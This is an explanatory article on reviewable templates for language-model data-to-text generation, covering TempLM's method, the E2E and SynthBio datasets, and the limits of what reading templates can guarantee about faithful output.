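# Reviewable Templates for Language Model Output and Their Cost in Fluency

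## Templates, language models and what is being traded

A reviewable template is a sentence with gaps that somebody has read before a computer uses it. A system that can write only by filling these gaps has a limited set of wordings, so a reviewer can read them all beforehand. A language model, a neural network that composes text piece by piece, has no such set. Its sentences tend to read better and vary more, but nobody can read them all in advance. In one approach, published in 2022, a language model writes the templates, people can read them, and the system then uses only those templates. This lets people check the wording, but the text may become stiffer, more repetitive or less complete.

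Take a restaurant listing that Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *TempLM*, gave to a language model:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| name | Starbucks |
| food | Chinese |
| near | the Crown Plaza Hotel |
| area | City Centre |

A template for such listings could be "[name] is a [food] restaurant in the [area], near [near]." Filled in from the listing, it gives "Starbucks is a Chinese restaurant in the City Centre, near the Crown Plaza Hotel." Without a template, the language model produced "The Chinese restaurant, the Crown Plaza Hotel, is located in the city centre," which misidentifies the hotel as the restaurant and omits Starbucks.

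The model was trained specifically for this job. When the name was Aromi and every other value stayed the same, it correctly wrote "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant in the city centre". The difference is that the name Starbucks did not occur in its training examples.

Before either system is used, a reviewer can learn different things about each. Reading the template once shows that the value of [near] will always follow the word "near" and never replace the name, whether the restaurant is Starbucks or one that has not opened yet. It does not show that the listing is correct or that every value will fit its gap. The template would repeat an odd listing, such as a Starbucks that serves Chinese food, and would produce "a Italian restaurant". The reviewer can run the language model on a few hundred listings, count results like the Aromi sentence as reassuring, and estimate how often the model goes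 wrong on similar listings.

### Turning records into text

The general task is data-to-text generation. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) distinguishes it from translation and summarising by its input, which is at least partly non-linguistic data. Typical outputs are weather forecasts, financial reports, football reports and summaries of patient data. In March 2014, the *Los Angeles Times* used such a system to report a minor earthquake near Beverly Hills within three minutes. The system inserted the incoming measurements into a prewritten text.

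Gatt and Krahmer list six decisions that a system has to make: which facts to include, in what order, which of them share a sentence, which words express them, how to refer to people and things, and how to join it all into grammatical sentences. The writer of a template makes nearly all of these decisions before any data arrives. Fixing them in advance makes the template rigid, because they cannot adapt to the case at hand, but it also lets a reviewer read them.

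The terms below recur throughout, with examples from the Starbucks listing.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The structured input that a text is to describe, made of fields and their values | The listing above |
| Field | A named slot in a record or template | [food], which here holds "Chinese" |
| Template | A sequence of fixed words and fields that becomes a text when a record fills the fields | "[name] serves [food] food." |
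| Fluency | How grammatical, natural and readable a text is, apart from whether it is true | "Starbucks serves Chinese food" is fluent; "Starbucks food Chinese serve" is not |
| Faithfulness | The property of a text that neither contradicts the record nor adds to it | "Starbucks serves cheap Chinese food" lacks it, since the record gives no price |
| Omission | A fact in the record that the text leaves out | "Starbucks is in the City Centre" leaves out the food and the hotel |
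| Auditability | The degree to which a person can establish in advance what a system may say, and afterwards why it said it | A reader of the template can rule out in advance that the hotel will turn into the restaurant |

Under these definitions, a text can be completely faithful and still omit information, as the Aromi sentence does by not mentioning the hotel. Omissions therefore have to be counted separately, and a system with no faithfulness errors may have avoided them partly by saying little.

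### Fluent and false, clumsy and true

Suppose a record lists Joseph Duch's nationality as Andorran and his occupation as writer. "Joseph Duch is an Andorran painter" is fluent but gets his occupation wrong, while "Joseph Duch is a Andorran writer" gets the facts right but uses the wrong article. The second sentence is a sample output in the instructions that Zhang and colleagues gave to volunteers who wrote templates. Their template had a separate [article] field for "a" or "an" to prevent this error, but something still has to choose the right value.

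A reader who judges a text by how it sounds will catch the second sentence and miss the first. *SynthBio* (Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2021) shows that texts can be almost equally fluent but differ widely in faithfulness. In the study, one language model, T5, wrote biographies from records in two ways. With beam search, the program keeps the few most probable continuations at each step; with sampling, it draws each next word partly at random. On the paper's own records, raters gave the beam-search biographies a mean of 3.7 for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, and the sampled ones 2.5. They judged 99 per cent of the beam-search biographies fluent, and 98 per cent of the sampled ones.

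Those fluency figures come from a coarse yes-or-no question. A stiff or monotonous text would probably still be rated fluent, so the ratings don't show whether templates read worse than free text. They do show that fluent prose is not evidence of an accurate description. The biographies in both groups also mentioned only about a third of the attributes in their records, and neither rating measures this omission.

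### From hand-written templates to neural networks and back

For a long time, people wrote the rules for generating text by hand. Gatt and Krahmer give a football template, "$player scored for $team in the $minute minute", in which the dollar signs mark the fields. Such templates give full control over the output and avoid ungrammatical sentences, but they take work to write and suit small domains that need little variation. The same goal could be reported as "Barcelona player Ivan Rakitic scored after four minutes" or in several other forms, and a template writer has to supply each form separately and decide when to use it. General grammar programs were more flexible but needed very detailed input. The field then moved to statistical methods, which learned their choices from collections of text, and later to neural networks that go from record to text in one step.

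Systems from the two traditions competed in the E2E Challenge, a public competition to generate descriptions of restaurants, which *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) reports in detail. Seventeen institutions submitted 62 systems. Of the 20 main entries, twelve were sequence-to-sequence neural networks, which read the record as one string and produce the text as another, three filled templates, and two followed handwritten rules. The neural systems generally did well on naturalness, and one of them won.

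Without added control, though, the neural systems often failed to express the record correctly. Most teams that used them therefore added a checker, typically a second program that compared several candidate texts and marked down those that omitted a field. The template systems didn't need one, because the fields in the record already determined the choice of template. The hand-engineered systems also beat some of the neural ones on overall quality and, more surprisingly, on the diversity and complexity of their sentences. So templates do not always reduce variety. The effect depends on how many templates there are, how good they are, and what they are compared with.

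Pretrained models then raised the standard of free writing. Of these, BART matters most for the template experiments of 2022. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained the network to reconstruct text after they had blanked out stretches of words and shuffled sentences. In one version, a single blank could replace any number of words, including none, so the network had to predict how many words were missing as well as which ones. The base model, which Zhang and colleagues used, is small, with six layers that process the input and six that generate the output. Fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training on examples of one task, adapts it to produce restaurant descriptions or biographies.

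Newer models are more accurate than BART. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025), six specialists judged texts that different systems had written from the same 100 sets of facts. A fine-tuned BART made major unsupported claims in 40 per cent of its texts, compared with 5 per cent for Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters that is itself no longer recent. The language was clumsy or ungrammatical in 20 per cent of BART's texts and 22 per cent of Llama's. The error rates from the 2022 experiments are therefore higher than a good current model's would be on such a task. But even with an error rate of 5 per cent, a reviewer still cannot tell beforehand which record will lead to the next false sentence.

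That is one reason templates did not disappear. Kasner and Dušek (2022) observe in *Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation* that rule-based systems remained in practical use while pretrained models led the benchmarks. Lango and Dušek name the obstacles to neural systems in industry: they are hard to interpret and control, produce made-up facts, and need a lot of computation.

Templates can re-enter such a system at different points, and their position determines how useful it is to review them. Kasner and Dušek place them before the neural models. They write one plain template for each kind of fact, such as "X serves Y food", fill it in, and let the models order, merge and rephrase the resulting sentences. The templates therefore control the models' input but not the final wording. TempLM, the 2022 system of Zhang and colleagues, places them after the model, which helps to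 produce the templates, and the reader sees only filled templates. Reading the templates amounts to reading the possible output only in this second arrangement. Lango and Dušek go further and have language models write an ordinary program, which then runs without the models.

A layer of templates between the model and the reader makes the system's possible wording easy to audit, but not the network's choices. In TempLM, the model still chooses which template to use for a record, and which variant of a value to insert when there are several, such as "a" or "an". It chooses the filled text that it computes to be most probable. The template and the record fully explain why a text contains a certain phrase. But the only explanation for why the model chose one template over another is that the network assigned it a higher probability, and the reasons for that lie in numbers that nobody has read.

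### Restaurants and invented biographies

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on two datasets, which test a template in different ways. The older one, E2E, was used in the restaurant competition. For *The E2E Dataset*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017) paid crowd workers to describe restaurants from short records. They showed some of the records as pictures so that the wording of the records would not influence the descriptions. The dataset has 50,602 pairs of a record and a text, with about eight texts per record and about 20 words per text. Each record has up to eight fields: name, type of establishment, food, price range, customer rating, area, a nearby landmark, and whether the place welcomes families. Zhang and colleagues count 109 combinations of these fields. For most of their tests, they kept only ten training examples for each combination, 1,090 in all, to see how the systems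 cope with little data.

The human texts in E2E are lively but not very faithful. One record describes Loch Fyne, a family-friendly French restaurant that costs less than £20. One worker calls it "perfect on the wallet", and another describes it as "providing wine and cheese at a low cost", which drops the word French and adds the wine and cheese. When Novikova and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand, the text left something out in 22 per cent and added something in 18 per cent. Some omissions are by design, because workers were allowed to skip what seemed unimportant. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026), which still uses the dataset, prints a record for a cheap pub with English food next to a description that includes "delicious Tuscan Beef" for £10.50. A model trained on such pairs learns to embellish. A metric that rewards similarity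 to the human texts will also reward some of the embellishment, so templates that stick to the record may score lower.

SynthBio consists of biographies of fictional people. Yuan and colleagues had a large language model draft the records and biographies, which human editors then corrected. The editors discarded 43 per cent of the drafted biographies as beyond repair and edited nearly all the others, at about four minutes each. The result was 2,249 records and 4,692 biographies covering eight occupations, including musician, scientist, spy and mountaineer.

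When Yuan and colleagues gave a model only the name of a real writer or athlete, it could produce correct facts about that person that were not in any record it was given. Such a sentence is true but still unfaithful, because faithfulness depends only on the record. The spy is invented so that the model has no memorized facts to draw on, and anything beyond the record is plainly an addition.

Templates are much harder to write for SynthBio than for the restaurant data. SynthBio has 78 fields, about twenty of which are filled in each record, and the biographies in the version Zhang and colleagues used are about 93 words long. A restaurant template is a sentence or two, while a biography template is a paragraph that has to get pronouns, dates, parents, schooling and cause of death right for people whose records don't all include the same facts. Each fixed word added to the template may be wrong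 for the next person.

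## Turning a language model into a set of templates

TempLM finds templates whose fixed words suit many records. A fine-tuned language model first describes a large number of records, and a program turns the descriptions into templates. TempLM then keeps the templates to which the model still assigns high probability when other records fill their fields. Zhang and colleagues compare this to distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, though in TempLM a list of sentences with gaps takes the place of the small network. Later systems replace the list with code. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) had a language model write a whole generator in Python, and Lango and Dušek then divided that work among several agents.

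### The objective

Let d be a record, t a template, and F(t, d) the text that results when the values of d fill the fields of t. With the template "[name] is a [food] restaurant" and the record for Aromi, F(t, d) is "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant". T is the template set, and the template budget B is the largest number of templates that T may contain. Zhang and colleagues look for the set T that maximises

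> the average over records d of [ max over t in T of log p(F(t, d) | d) ], subject to |T| ≤ B.

The term p(F(t, d) | d) is the probability of the filled text as a description of the record. To compute the expression for a given set of templates, one fills every template from each record, finds the highest log probability among each record's texts, and averages these values over all the records.

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given the record and the tokens before it. The probability of a text is the product over all its tokens, so even a natural sentence of twenty words has a tiny probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of numbers that are zero or negative, and a sum nearer to zero means a more probable text. Logarithms also give very improbable texts a large effect on the total. When a text falls from a probability of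 one in a hundred to one in a million, its log probability drops by 9.2, whereas a rise from one in a hundred to one in ten adds only 2.3. A set of templates that works well for most records can therefore score worse than a set that is merely tolerable for all of them, if its texts for a few records are very improbable.

The budget favours general templates. Only the best template for each record counts, so without a budget the ideal set could hold a finished text for every record. Under a budget, "The restaurant name is Aromi" takes up a place but helps with only one restaurant, while "The restaurant name is [name]" helps with all of them. "Aromi" is a lexicalised value, a value left among the fixed words, and it makes the text false for any restaurant with another name. Such templates have a very low probability given most records, so a good set contains few of them.

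Nobody can evaluate the true p, the probability that people would describe a record in a certain way, so Zhang and colleagues treat the probabilities of their fine-tuned BART as the ground truth. The formula therefore has no term for faithfulness. A template with the wrong cuisine usually gets a lower probability, because the model has learnt that descriptions repeat the cuisine in the record. But the restaurant data also contain embellishments, and BART may have learnt to assign one of them a high probability for most records. A template that includes it can then score well, so someone still has to read the templates to catch it.

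Finding the exact best set of templates is impractical. Any sequence of words and fields is a possible template, so the number of candidates is unlimited. Even choosing five templates from 50 candidates allows 2,118,760 possible sets, and the value of each template depends on the others in the set. *Distributed Submodular Maximization* (2014) describes a similar task, which is to pick a few images as exemplars and assign every other image to the exemplar it most resembles. That task is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time as the collection grows.

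A well-known greedy method for such tasks adds the item that improves the set most, then repeats until the budget runs out. It reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. But according to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the guarantee for exemplar problems assumes similarity scores of zero or more. Log probabilities are negative, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly. Zhang and colleagues instead split the problem into small pieces, without a guarantee of how close the result comes to the best set.

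### From records to candidate templates

If one already knew the best template set, one could group the records by the template that suits each of them best, and then look for a single template for each group. Since the best set isn't known in advance, Zhang and colleagues use a rough substitute for this grouping. In the restaurant data, they cluster records that have the same combination of fields, which gives the 109 clusters. A template that mentions a price range is then only used for records that have one. In SynthBio, they group the people by occupation, which gives eight clusters. Two spies may well have different fields filled in, so a template that suits one of them can require a fact that is missing from the other's record.

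The budget now applies to each cluster, with five templates per cluster in the restaurant data and ten in SynthBio. That allows at most 545 restaurant templates and 80 biography templates.

The code that Zhang and colleagues released first fine-tunes two separate copies of BART. One learns to write a description from a record, with ten passes over the 1,090 restaurant examples or five over the 2,896 biographies in the training set. The other learns to fill blanks in a description, and the procedure uses it only later, for repairs.

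Ten records per cluster is a small sample for judging whether a template is general, so TempLM creates new restaurant records by recombining values from the existing ones until each cluster has 50. The idea comes from *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Jia and Liang, 2016), which deals with programs that translate sentences into a formal language. Jia and Liang derived a grammar from their training pairs and sampled new pairs from it. TempLM needs only new records, because the fine-tuned BART can write the texts. This avoids paying for more descriptions and produces some combinations that no crowd worker described. Zhang and colleagues did not use recombination for SynthBio.

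BART then describes each record using beam search, and the program delexicalises the result by replacing any of the record's values it finds in the text with their fields. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant with a so-so rating", which becomes "[name] is a [food] restaurant with a so-so rating". The record gives the rating as "3 out of 5" or "average", so the program finds no match for "so-so" and leaves it in place. The template would therefore give the wrong rating for a restaurant with top marks.

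### Why human prose makes poorer templates

Older template systems delexicalised descriptions written by people, so they ran into the "so-so" problem far more often. For a rating of "3 out of 5", one person writes "3 stars" and another writes "average". A program could not match "perfect on the wallet", one E2E worker's phrase for Loch Fyne, with the price in the record. The other worker's description added wine and cheese, and delexicalising it would produce a template that mentions them for every restaurant.

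A fine-tuned model is trained on many descriptions of similar records, and beam search looks for a wording to which the model gives high probability. The result tends to be a common phrasing rather than one worker's unusual wording, and common phrasings more often repeat the value as it appears in the record. The objective is also less demanding than those of older methods, because a template has to match only one probable way of describing a record, rather than account for all the ways people might describe it.

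Zhang and colleagues found that, on the restaurant data, 37 per cent of templates from human descriptions still contained a lexicalised value, compared with 21 per cent of those from BART's descriptions before any filtering or repair. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because BART described the enlarged set of records and people described only the original ones. The counting program also detected only paraphrases on a fixed list, so it probably missed some in both groups. Even BART's rate of about one in five is high, which is why the remaining steps exist.

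Indirect evidence from other kinds of text makes it more plausible that model output is easier to turn into templates than human writing. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) labelled every word with its part of speech and searched for sequences of labels that recur across texts. Language models repeated these patterns more often than the human reference texts did. When OLMo-7B, an open model, summarised film reviews, about 96 to 98 per cent of its summaries contained at least one of the common six-word patterns, whatever sampling settings the researchers used. The figures don't carry over to restaurant records, because the patterns are grammatical outlines without fixed words and the tasks were summarisation and free writing.

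### Scoring a template on other records

The next step is automatic validation, in which the model's own probabilities rank the candidates and no person takes part. The program fills a candidate from other records in its cluster, has BART compute the log probability of each filled text, and adds up the results:

> score(t) = the sum over records d′ in the cluster of log p(F(t, d′) | d′)

For each restaurant cluster, it keeps the five highest-scoring candidates. Dividing the sum by the number of records gives an average without changing the order.

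This example uses three records that contain only a name and a food, and two candidates that both began as descriptions of Aromi. The probabilities below are invented, and their natural logarithms are in brackets.

| Record | "[name] is a [food] restaurant" | "[name] provides food from China" |
|---|---|---|
| Aromi, Chinese | 0.02 (−3.9) | 0.03 (−3.5) |
| Loch Fyne, French | 0.02 (−3.9) | 0.00001 (−11.5) |
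| Cotto, English | 0.002 (−6.2) | 0.00001 (−11.5) |
| Average log probability | −4.7 | −8.8 |

For Aromi alone, the China template is the better of the two, so the program would keep it if it judged each template only by the record it came from. The problem appears with the other two records, because "Loch Fyne provides food from China" is a very improbable description of a French restaurant. When the program has room for only one template, it therefore keeps "[name] is a [food] restaurant". Zhang and colleagues show a longer version of the China template, marked as rejected, in their overview of the method.

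Ranking candidates one by one may not produce the best set. The original objective scores each record with its best template, so the set with both templates scores (−3.5 − 3.9 − 6.2) / 3, or about −4.5, slightly better than the −4.7 of the first template alone. Ranking by average score also drops a template that is excellent for a third of the records but poor for the rest, and the five templates it keeps may be close variants of one another. This probably reduces variety somewhat, but it mostly helps a reviewer, because templates that suit only a third of the records often contain a lexicalised value.

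### Fields for articles, pronouns and other function words

Cotto has a low probability in the first column because the filled text is "Cotto is a English restaurant", with "a" instead of "an". To fix this, Zhang and colleagues add an [article] field to the records, along with fields for other function words. When the templates are used, the selector picks a value for any of these fields that has several. The selector is the same BART model that wrote the descriptions, and it also picks the template.

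| Added field for biographies | Possible values | What determines the value |
|---|---|---|
| Article | a, an | The selector |
| Form of "be" | is, are, was, were | The selector |
| Number | one to ten | The selector |
| Subject pronoun | he, she, they | The gender field in the record |
| Object pronoun | him, her, them | The gender field in the record |
| Possessive | his, her, their | The gender field in the record |
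| Relation | son, daughter | The gender field in the record |

With these fields, a biography can open with "[name] [be] [article] [nationality] [occupation]." and suit a Turkish writer as well as an English one.

For the restaurant records, the program adds only the article field and rewords some values. The family-friendliness field holds "yes" or "no", which don't fit into a sentence, so the program replaces "yes" with "family friendly" and "family-friendly", and "no" with "not family friendly" and "not family-friendly". Names can appear with or without a capital letter. In the biographies, the program splits dates into day, month and year, so that one template can print "4 June 1931" and another "June 4, 1931".

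Some of these choices can do more harm than others. A wrong article only makes the grammar clumsy, but a wrong form of "be" can change the facts, since "was a writer" suggests that the person is dead. The number field is riskier still. If a template reads "the couple had [number] children", the selector picks a word from one to ten, and a wrong pick makes a false statement in a sentence that looked fine to its reader. The pronouns are safer because they follow the record. However, the list includes "they" for a non-binary person, such as Joseph Duch in the instructions for volunteers, but has no third option alongside "son" and "daughter".

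### Finding and replacing the words that do not generalise

A template can rank among the best in its cluster and still contain a problematic phrase like "so-so". TempLM rewrites the problematic part instead of discarding the template. This step, called refinement, is also automatic.

The program first has to find the words in the template that fit only some records. It fills the template with data from many records and computes how probable each template token is given the text before it. Because "the Crown Plaza Hotel" takes up more tokens than "Subway", the program uses an alignment to match the template's tokens across the filled-in versions. The word "restaurant" should be probable for most records, and "so-so" only for records with a middling rating.

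Next, a parser divides the template into grammatical phrases, and the program averages the token scores within each phrase. On the restaurant data, it deletes every phrase whose average log probability is below −2. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in this kind of code, that is a typical probability of about 0.14 per token. Zhang and colleagues found that removing one bad word at a time made the results worse, because the program had to judge each remaining word next to other bad words.

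The copy of BART that fills blanks then supplies a replacement. It learnt to do this from texts in which the program had hidden a random stretch of up to ten words. On its own, it would fill the blank for one record with ordinary words, so it might write "excellent" for a restaurant rated five out of five and bring the problem back. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the search to look for one phrase that suits many records at once, a method they call consensus beam search.

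1. Start with an empty phrase in the blank, and fill the rest of the template from each of the chosen records.
2. Consider every token in the vocabulary and every field as the next item. For each record, compute the probability of the phrase so far with this item added. If the item is a field, use the record's own value, so that [rating] stands for "3 out of 5" in one case and "5 out of 5" in another.
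3. Average the log probabilities across the records.
4. Keep the few phrases with the highest averages, extend each of them in the same way up to a maximum length, and put the best one into the template.

Ordinary beam search generates text for one record at a time and can choose only words. Here are three possible items for the blank in "[name] is a [food] restaurant with a ___ rating", again with invented probabilities.

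| Next item | Record with 3 out of 5 | Record with 5 out of 5 | Record with 1 out of 5 | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so-so | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −3.5 |
| good | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.7 |
| [rating] | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.8 |

The template uses the field instead of fixed wording because the field's value changes with the record. Likewise, [rating] replaces "so-so" in the overview by Zhang and colleagues.

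Averaging logarithms instead of plain probabilities helps because it can nearly rule out a word that is almost impossible for even one record. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.9 for one record and 0.0001 for two others, while a neutral word has 0.1 for all three. The plain averages are 0.3 and 0.1, which favors the word that suits only one record. The averages of the logarithms are −6.2 and −2.3, so the neutral word has the higher average.

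A phrase that states less is compatible with more records, so when no field fits the blank, the search may settle on vague wording and leave the fact out. The search can also be only as strict as the sample of records. If all the records happen to describe places that serve cheap food, "cheap" will appear to generalise, and recombining values only helps if the cluster contains other prices.

Zhang and colleagues show one repair in a biography template. The token scores flagged "south korea", a specific value written into the template, and "married", which was missing its verb. The search replaced the country with fields and put "was" before "married". The scores also often flagged words after "and" by mistake, because so many words can follow "and" that each gets a small share of the probability. These false alarms did little damage because the blank-filling model has access to the words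 on both sides of the gap and typically put the same words back.

After refinement the set is ready for use. People can read and correct it at this point, but the method doesn't require them to.

### How the selector uses the set

When a new record arrives, the program finds its cluster and fills every template in that cluster. It works through each template from left to right, copying the fixed words. Where a field has several values, it inserts the one to which BART assigns the highest probability at that point. BART then computes the probability of each finished text, and the program returns the most probable text.

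In the overview by Zhang and colleagues, the record describes Subway as serving Chinese food, with a rating of either "high" or "5 out of 5". The selector picks "high" for one template, which gives "Subway provides Chinese food with a high rating." It picks "5 out of 5" for the other, which gives "Subway is a Chinese restaurant with a 5 out of 5 rating." The program returns the sentence with "high".

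To save time, the selector compares only the first token of each value. Zhang and colleagues report that this makes the system at least as fast as ordinary generation with the same model. The shortcut also makes some choices arbitrary, because the selector cannot distinguish values that begin with the same token, as "family friendly" and "family-friendly" probably do.

A subtler problem with working from left to right is that the selector can insert the wrong article. After "Joseph Duch is", the text might continue with "a writer from Andorra" or "an Andorran writer", and BART predicts the article without seeing the template's next field. If "a" is more probable, the selector inserts it even when the next field is "Andorran", which produces "a Andorran". The mistake lowers the probability of the finished text, so a different template may still be chosen, but the program does not go back and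 correct the article.

If only "[name] is a [food] restaurant" survives the earlier filtering, all three invented records get that template, including Cotto, for which the sentence is ungrammatical. If the China template also survives, Aromi gets "Aromi provides food from China", because BART gives it a higher probability (0.03 against 0.02), and the other two still get the general template. All three texts are true, but the China template would be false for Loch Fyne, and only BART's probabilities prevent it from being selected there. Automatic validation removes most templates of this sort before selection, so the truth of the output depends less on the selector.

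### Templates made of hidden states

*Learning Neural Templates for Text Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2018) describes an earlier neural system whose "templates" a reviewer cannot read in the same way. The network treats a text as a series of segments of up to four words, and each segment belongs to a hidden state, a numbered category that the network learns without labelled examples. One version for the restaurant data had 60 states. Training considers all the possible ways of dividing a text into segments and adjusts the network to make the human descriptions as probable as possible.

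A program then finds the most probable division of each training text into segments and records the sequence of their states. The text about a restaurant called The Golden Palace has 17 segments, and the first are "The Golden Palace" (state 55), "is a" (59), "coffee shop" (12), "providing" (3), "Indian" (50) and "food" (1). Wiseman and colleagues treat each sequence of states as a template and keep the 100 most common. To describe a new record, the network writes a text for each template, one segment at a time, producing words or copying them from the record. The system returns the text with the highest combined probability.

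Wiseman and colleagues could control which facts a text included, and in what order, by changing the sequence of states and leaving the record alone. The states tend to have a recognisable meaning. On the restaurant data, among the states that mostly repeat the record, about 82 per cent of the words that a state produced came from the same kind of field. On a large collection of Wikipedia biographies the figure was only about 37 per cent, but there the network had 135 states to cover some 1,700 kinds of field.

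But a state does not determine the exact words. Wiseman and colleagues print several descriptions of a restaurant called Travellers Rest Beefeater, whose record gives a rating, an area and a nearby landmark but no food. One sequence begins with the same six states as the text about The Golden Palace. State 50, which produced "Indian" in that text, had no cuisine to copy here, and the network wrote "riverside food". Using another sequence, it wrote "3 star food". Someone who had read all 100 sequences beforehand, with typical phrases listed beside each state number, would have seen a sensible plan for a sentence about cuisine but neither of these phrases.

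A reader of the TempLM template "[name] provides [food] food" could have ruled out both, because only a value of [food] can fill the second gap.

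## What reading every template can establish

Because TempLM can only fill in templates, Zhang and colleagues conclude that every text it returns will be faithful "as long as none of the templates contains hallucination or inconsistency." A hallucination here is a statement that the record does not support, and an inconsistency is one that contradicts the record.

Clean templates alone don't get a reviewer all the way to true texts. Suppose someone has read and approved a whole set, and now wants to conclude that every text a customer sees will be true. The conclusion follows if four things hold:

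- No template asserts anything that its fields do not supply.
- The values in the record are correct.
- Each template suits every value that its fields may receive.
- Nothing rewrites the text after the program has filled the template.

The selector is not on this list because if every available text is accurate, the output will be accurate whichever one the network picks, so nobody has to understand the network. Reading the templates can settle most of whether their fixed words are accurate, but the rest depends on the database, values that nobody has seen yet, and the software around the templates. A text can be faithful to its record even when the record's values are wrong, but those values must be correct for the text to be true.

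### Words that no field supplies

The obvious failures are lexicalised values, as in "[name] provides food from China", and embellishments, as in "[name] serves delicious [food] food". A reader who knows that the restaurant records have no field for taste will strike out "delicious". Other additions, such as "next door" in "[name] is next door to [near]", are easier to miss. The [near] field only holds a landmark in the neighbourhood, which may be ten minutes' walk from the restaurant. To catch this, the reviewer needs the definition of each field as well as the template.

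A gap can also add information if its value doesn't come from the record. For example, the selector freely picks the value of the [number] field in the biographies. Zhang and colleagues print a biography of an invented German writer, Helmuth von Schneider, who had no children, so "the couple had [number] children" would be false with any of the ten values. Fields like this are an exception to the rule that the selector's choice doesn't matter, so a reviewer has to check where each field's value comes from and could approve [number] only where a fact in the record determines it.

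### A wrong price in the record

If a database lists Aromi's price range as "cheap" when a meal there costs more than £30, the template "[name] is a [price] [food] restaurant" will produce "Aromi is a cheap Chinese restaurant", which is faithful to the data but false. Reading the templates can't reveal this mistake because it is in the database, so somebody has to check the data as well.

Free-text fields can also introduce wording that no reader of the templates has seen. If a restaurant owner types "Aromi, the best noodles in town" into the name field, the program copies the advertisement into every text about the restaurant. Approving a set of templates therefore gives little assurance about the output unless the system also restricts what the fields accept.

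A language model may handle a wrong record differently. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models three kinds of records: real facts, facts altered by swapping real names, places and dates, and facts about invented ones. One altered record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the historical year, despite instructions to keep all values exactly. In another output it disputed an album release date of 1848, which was before the singer's birth.

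A customer who wants the truth is better off with 1620 than with what a template would print, but a reviewer has a problem, because nobody knows beforehand which values the model will replace. The same tendency could lead it to replace a correct but surprising value, such as a new owner or a changed address, with a familiar one that is out of date. Kochelka and colleagues tried a stronger instruction, telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative and not to correct it, but the average faithfulness score moved by only about a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale. With a template, whoever finds the wrong date in the record knows exactly what the text contained and can fix the text by correcting the record.

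### Values that change what a sentence implies

The template "Despite its [price] prices, [name] is [family]" takes all its facts from the record. The word "despite" adds an implication, which depends on the values:

| Price | Family | What the filled sentence implies | Is that plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | family friendly | Expensive restaurants tend not to suit families | Yes |
| cheap | family friendly | Cheap restaurants tend not to suit families | No |
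| high | not family friendly | Expensive restaurants tend to suit families | No |
| cheap | not family friendly | Cheap restaurants tend to suit families | Yes |

A reviewer who reads the template with an expensive, family-friendly restaurant in mind will see nothing wrong with it. Filling in every possible value reveals the problem. Zhang and colleagues list seven values for price range, which with two values for family-friendliness gives 14 combinations, few enough for a reviewer to read them all. One begins "Despite its less than £20 prices", which no reviewer would have approved. Names and landmarks have no complete list, so the reviewer has to judge whether any possible value could make the sentence wrong. This is usually safe for names, because they rarely change the meaning of the words around them. It is less safe for a field such as cause of death, where the template "[name] died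 peacefully of [cause]" would be wrong for someone who was murdered.

Reviewers may disagree even when they can see all the values. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, define a misleading passage as one that is likely to give a wrong or biased impression even if it is not strictly false. Their example is a text saying that a television actor "used to be" popular, which suggests that the actor has died, although the record gives only an occupation and a date of birth. Three researchers with long experience of such texts marked the errors in 240 of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.55 for the number of incorrect facts in a text and 0.03 for the number of misleading passages.

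Language models used as judges did no better. On the same 48 weather reports, GPT-5.1 marked 7 passages as misleading and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 57.

These judgments concern finished texts, and a template might be easier to discuss because reviewers can compare several fillings side by side. Still, two careful people could disagree about whether "despite" is misleading, so reviewers can be less sure that a set contains nothing misleading than that it contains no wrong cuisine. Template writers can avoid part of the problem by joining facts with "and" instead of words such as "despite", "although" and "so", though this makes the prose flatter.

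### A rewriter after the templates

Some systems use templates only for a first draft. In the dialogue system of Kale and Rastogi (2020), templates express the content of a reply in plain sentences, which a neural model then rewrites as a natural response. Kale and Rastogi wrote a separate template for each combination of subject area, type of reply and slot (the equivalent of a field). *SynthDST* (2024), which describes a later method for producing artificial dialogues, reports that they needed more than 200. A team could read all of these templates without reading any sentence that a user will see.

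Kasner and Dušek measured what can go wrong between the templates and the final text. They wrote 354 templates for WebNLG, a collection of encyclopaedic facts about people, places and other subjects, and eight for the restaurant data. For a restaurant called Wildwood, the templates produce four short sentences on the type of place, the food, the area and a nearby landmark. The second is "Wildwood serves French food." The neural models merge the four sentences into two, beginning with "Wildwood is a restaurant serving French food." The merged version reads better and keeps all the facts.

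Kasner and Dušek examined 100 WebNLG texts from each of six versions of the system and counted between 27 and 40 wrongly merged facts per version. Typically, the templates state that X was born in Y and that X worked as Z, and the rewriter produces "X worked as Z in Y". Both original sentences may be true, and a reviewer would have approved both templates, but neither gives a place of work. On the restaurant data, they found only 0 to 2 such errors per 100 texts. Every fact in a restaurant record describes the same restaurant, so the models have fewer chances to attach one to the wrong thing.

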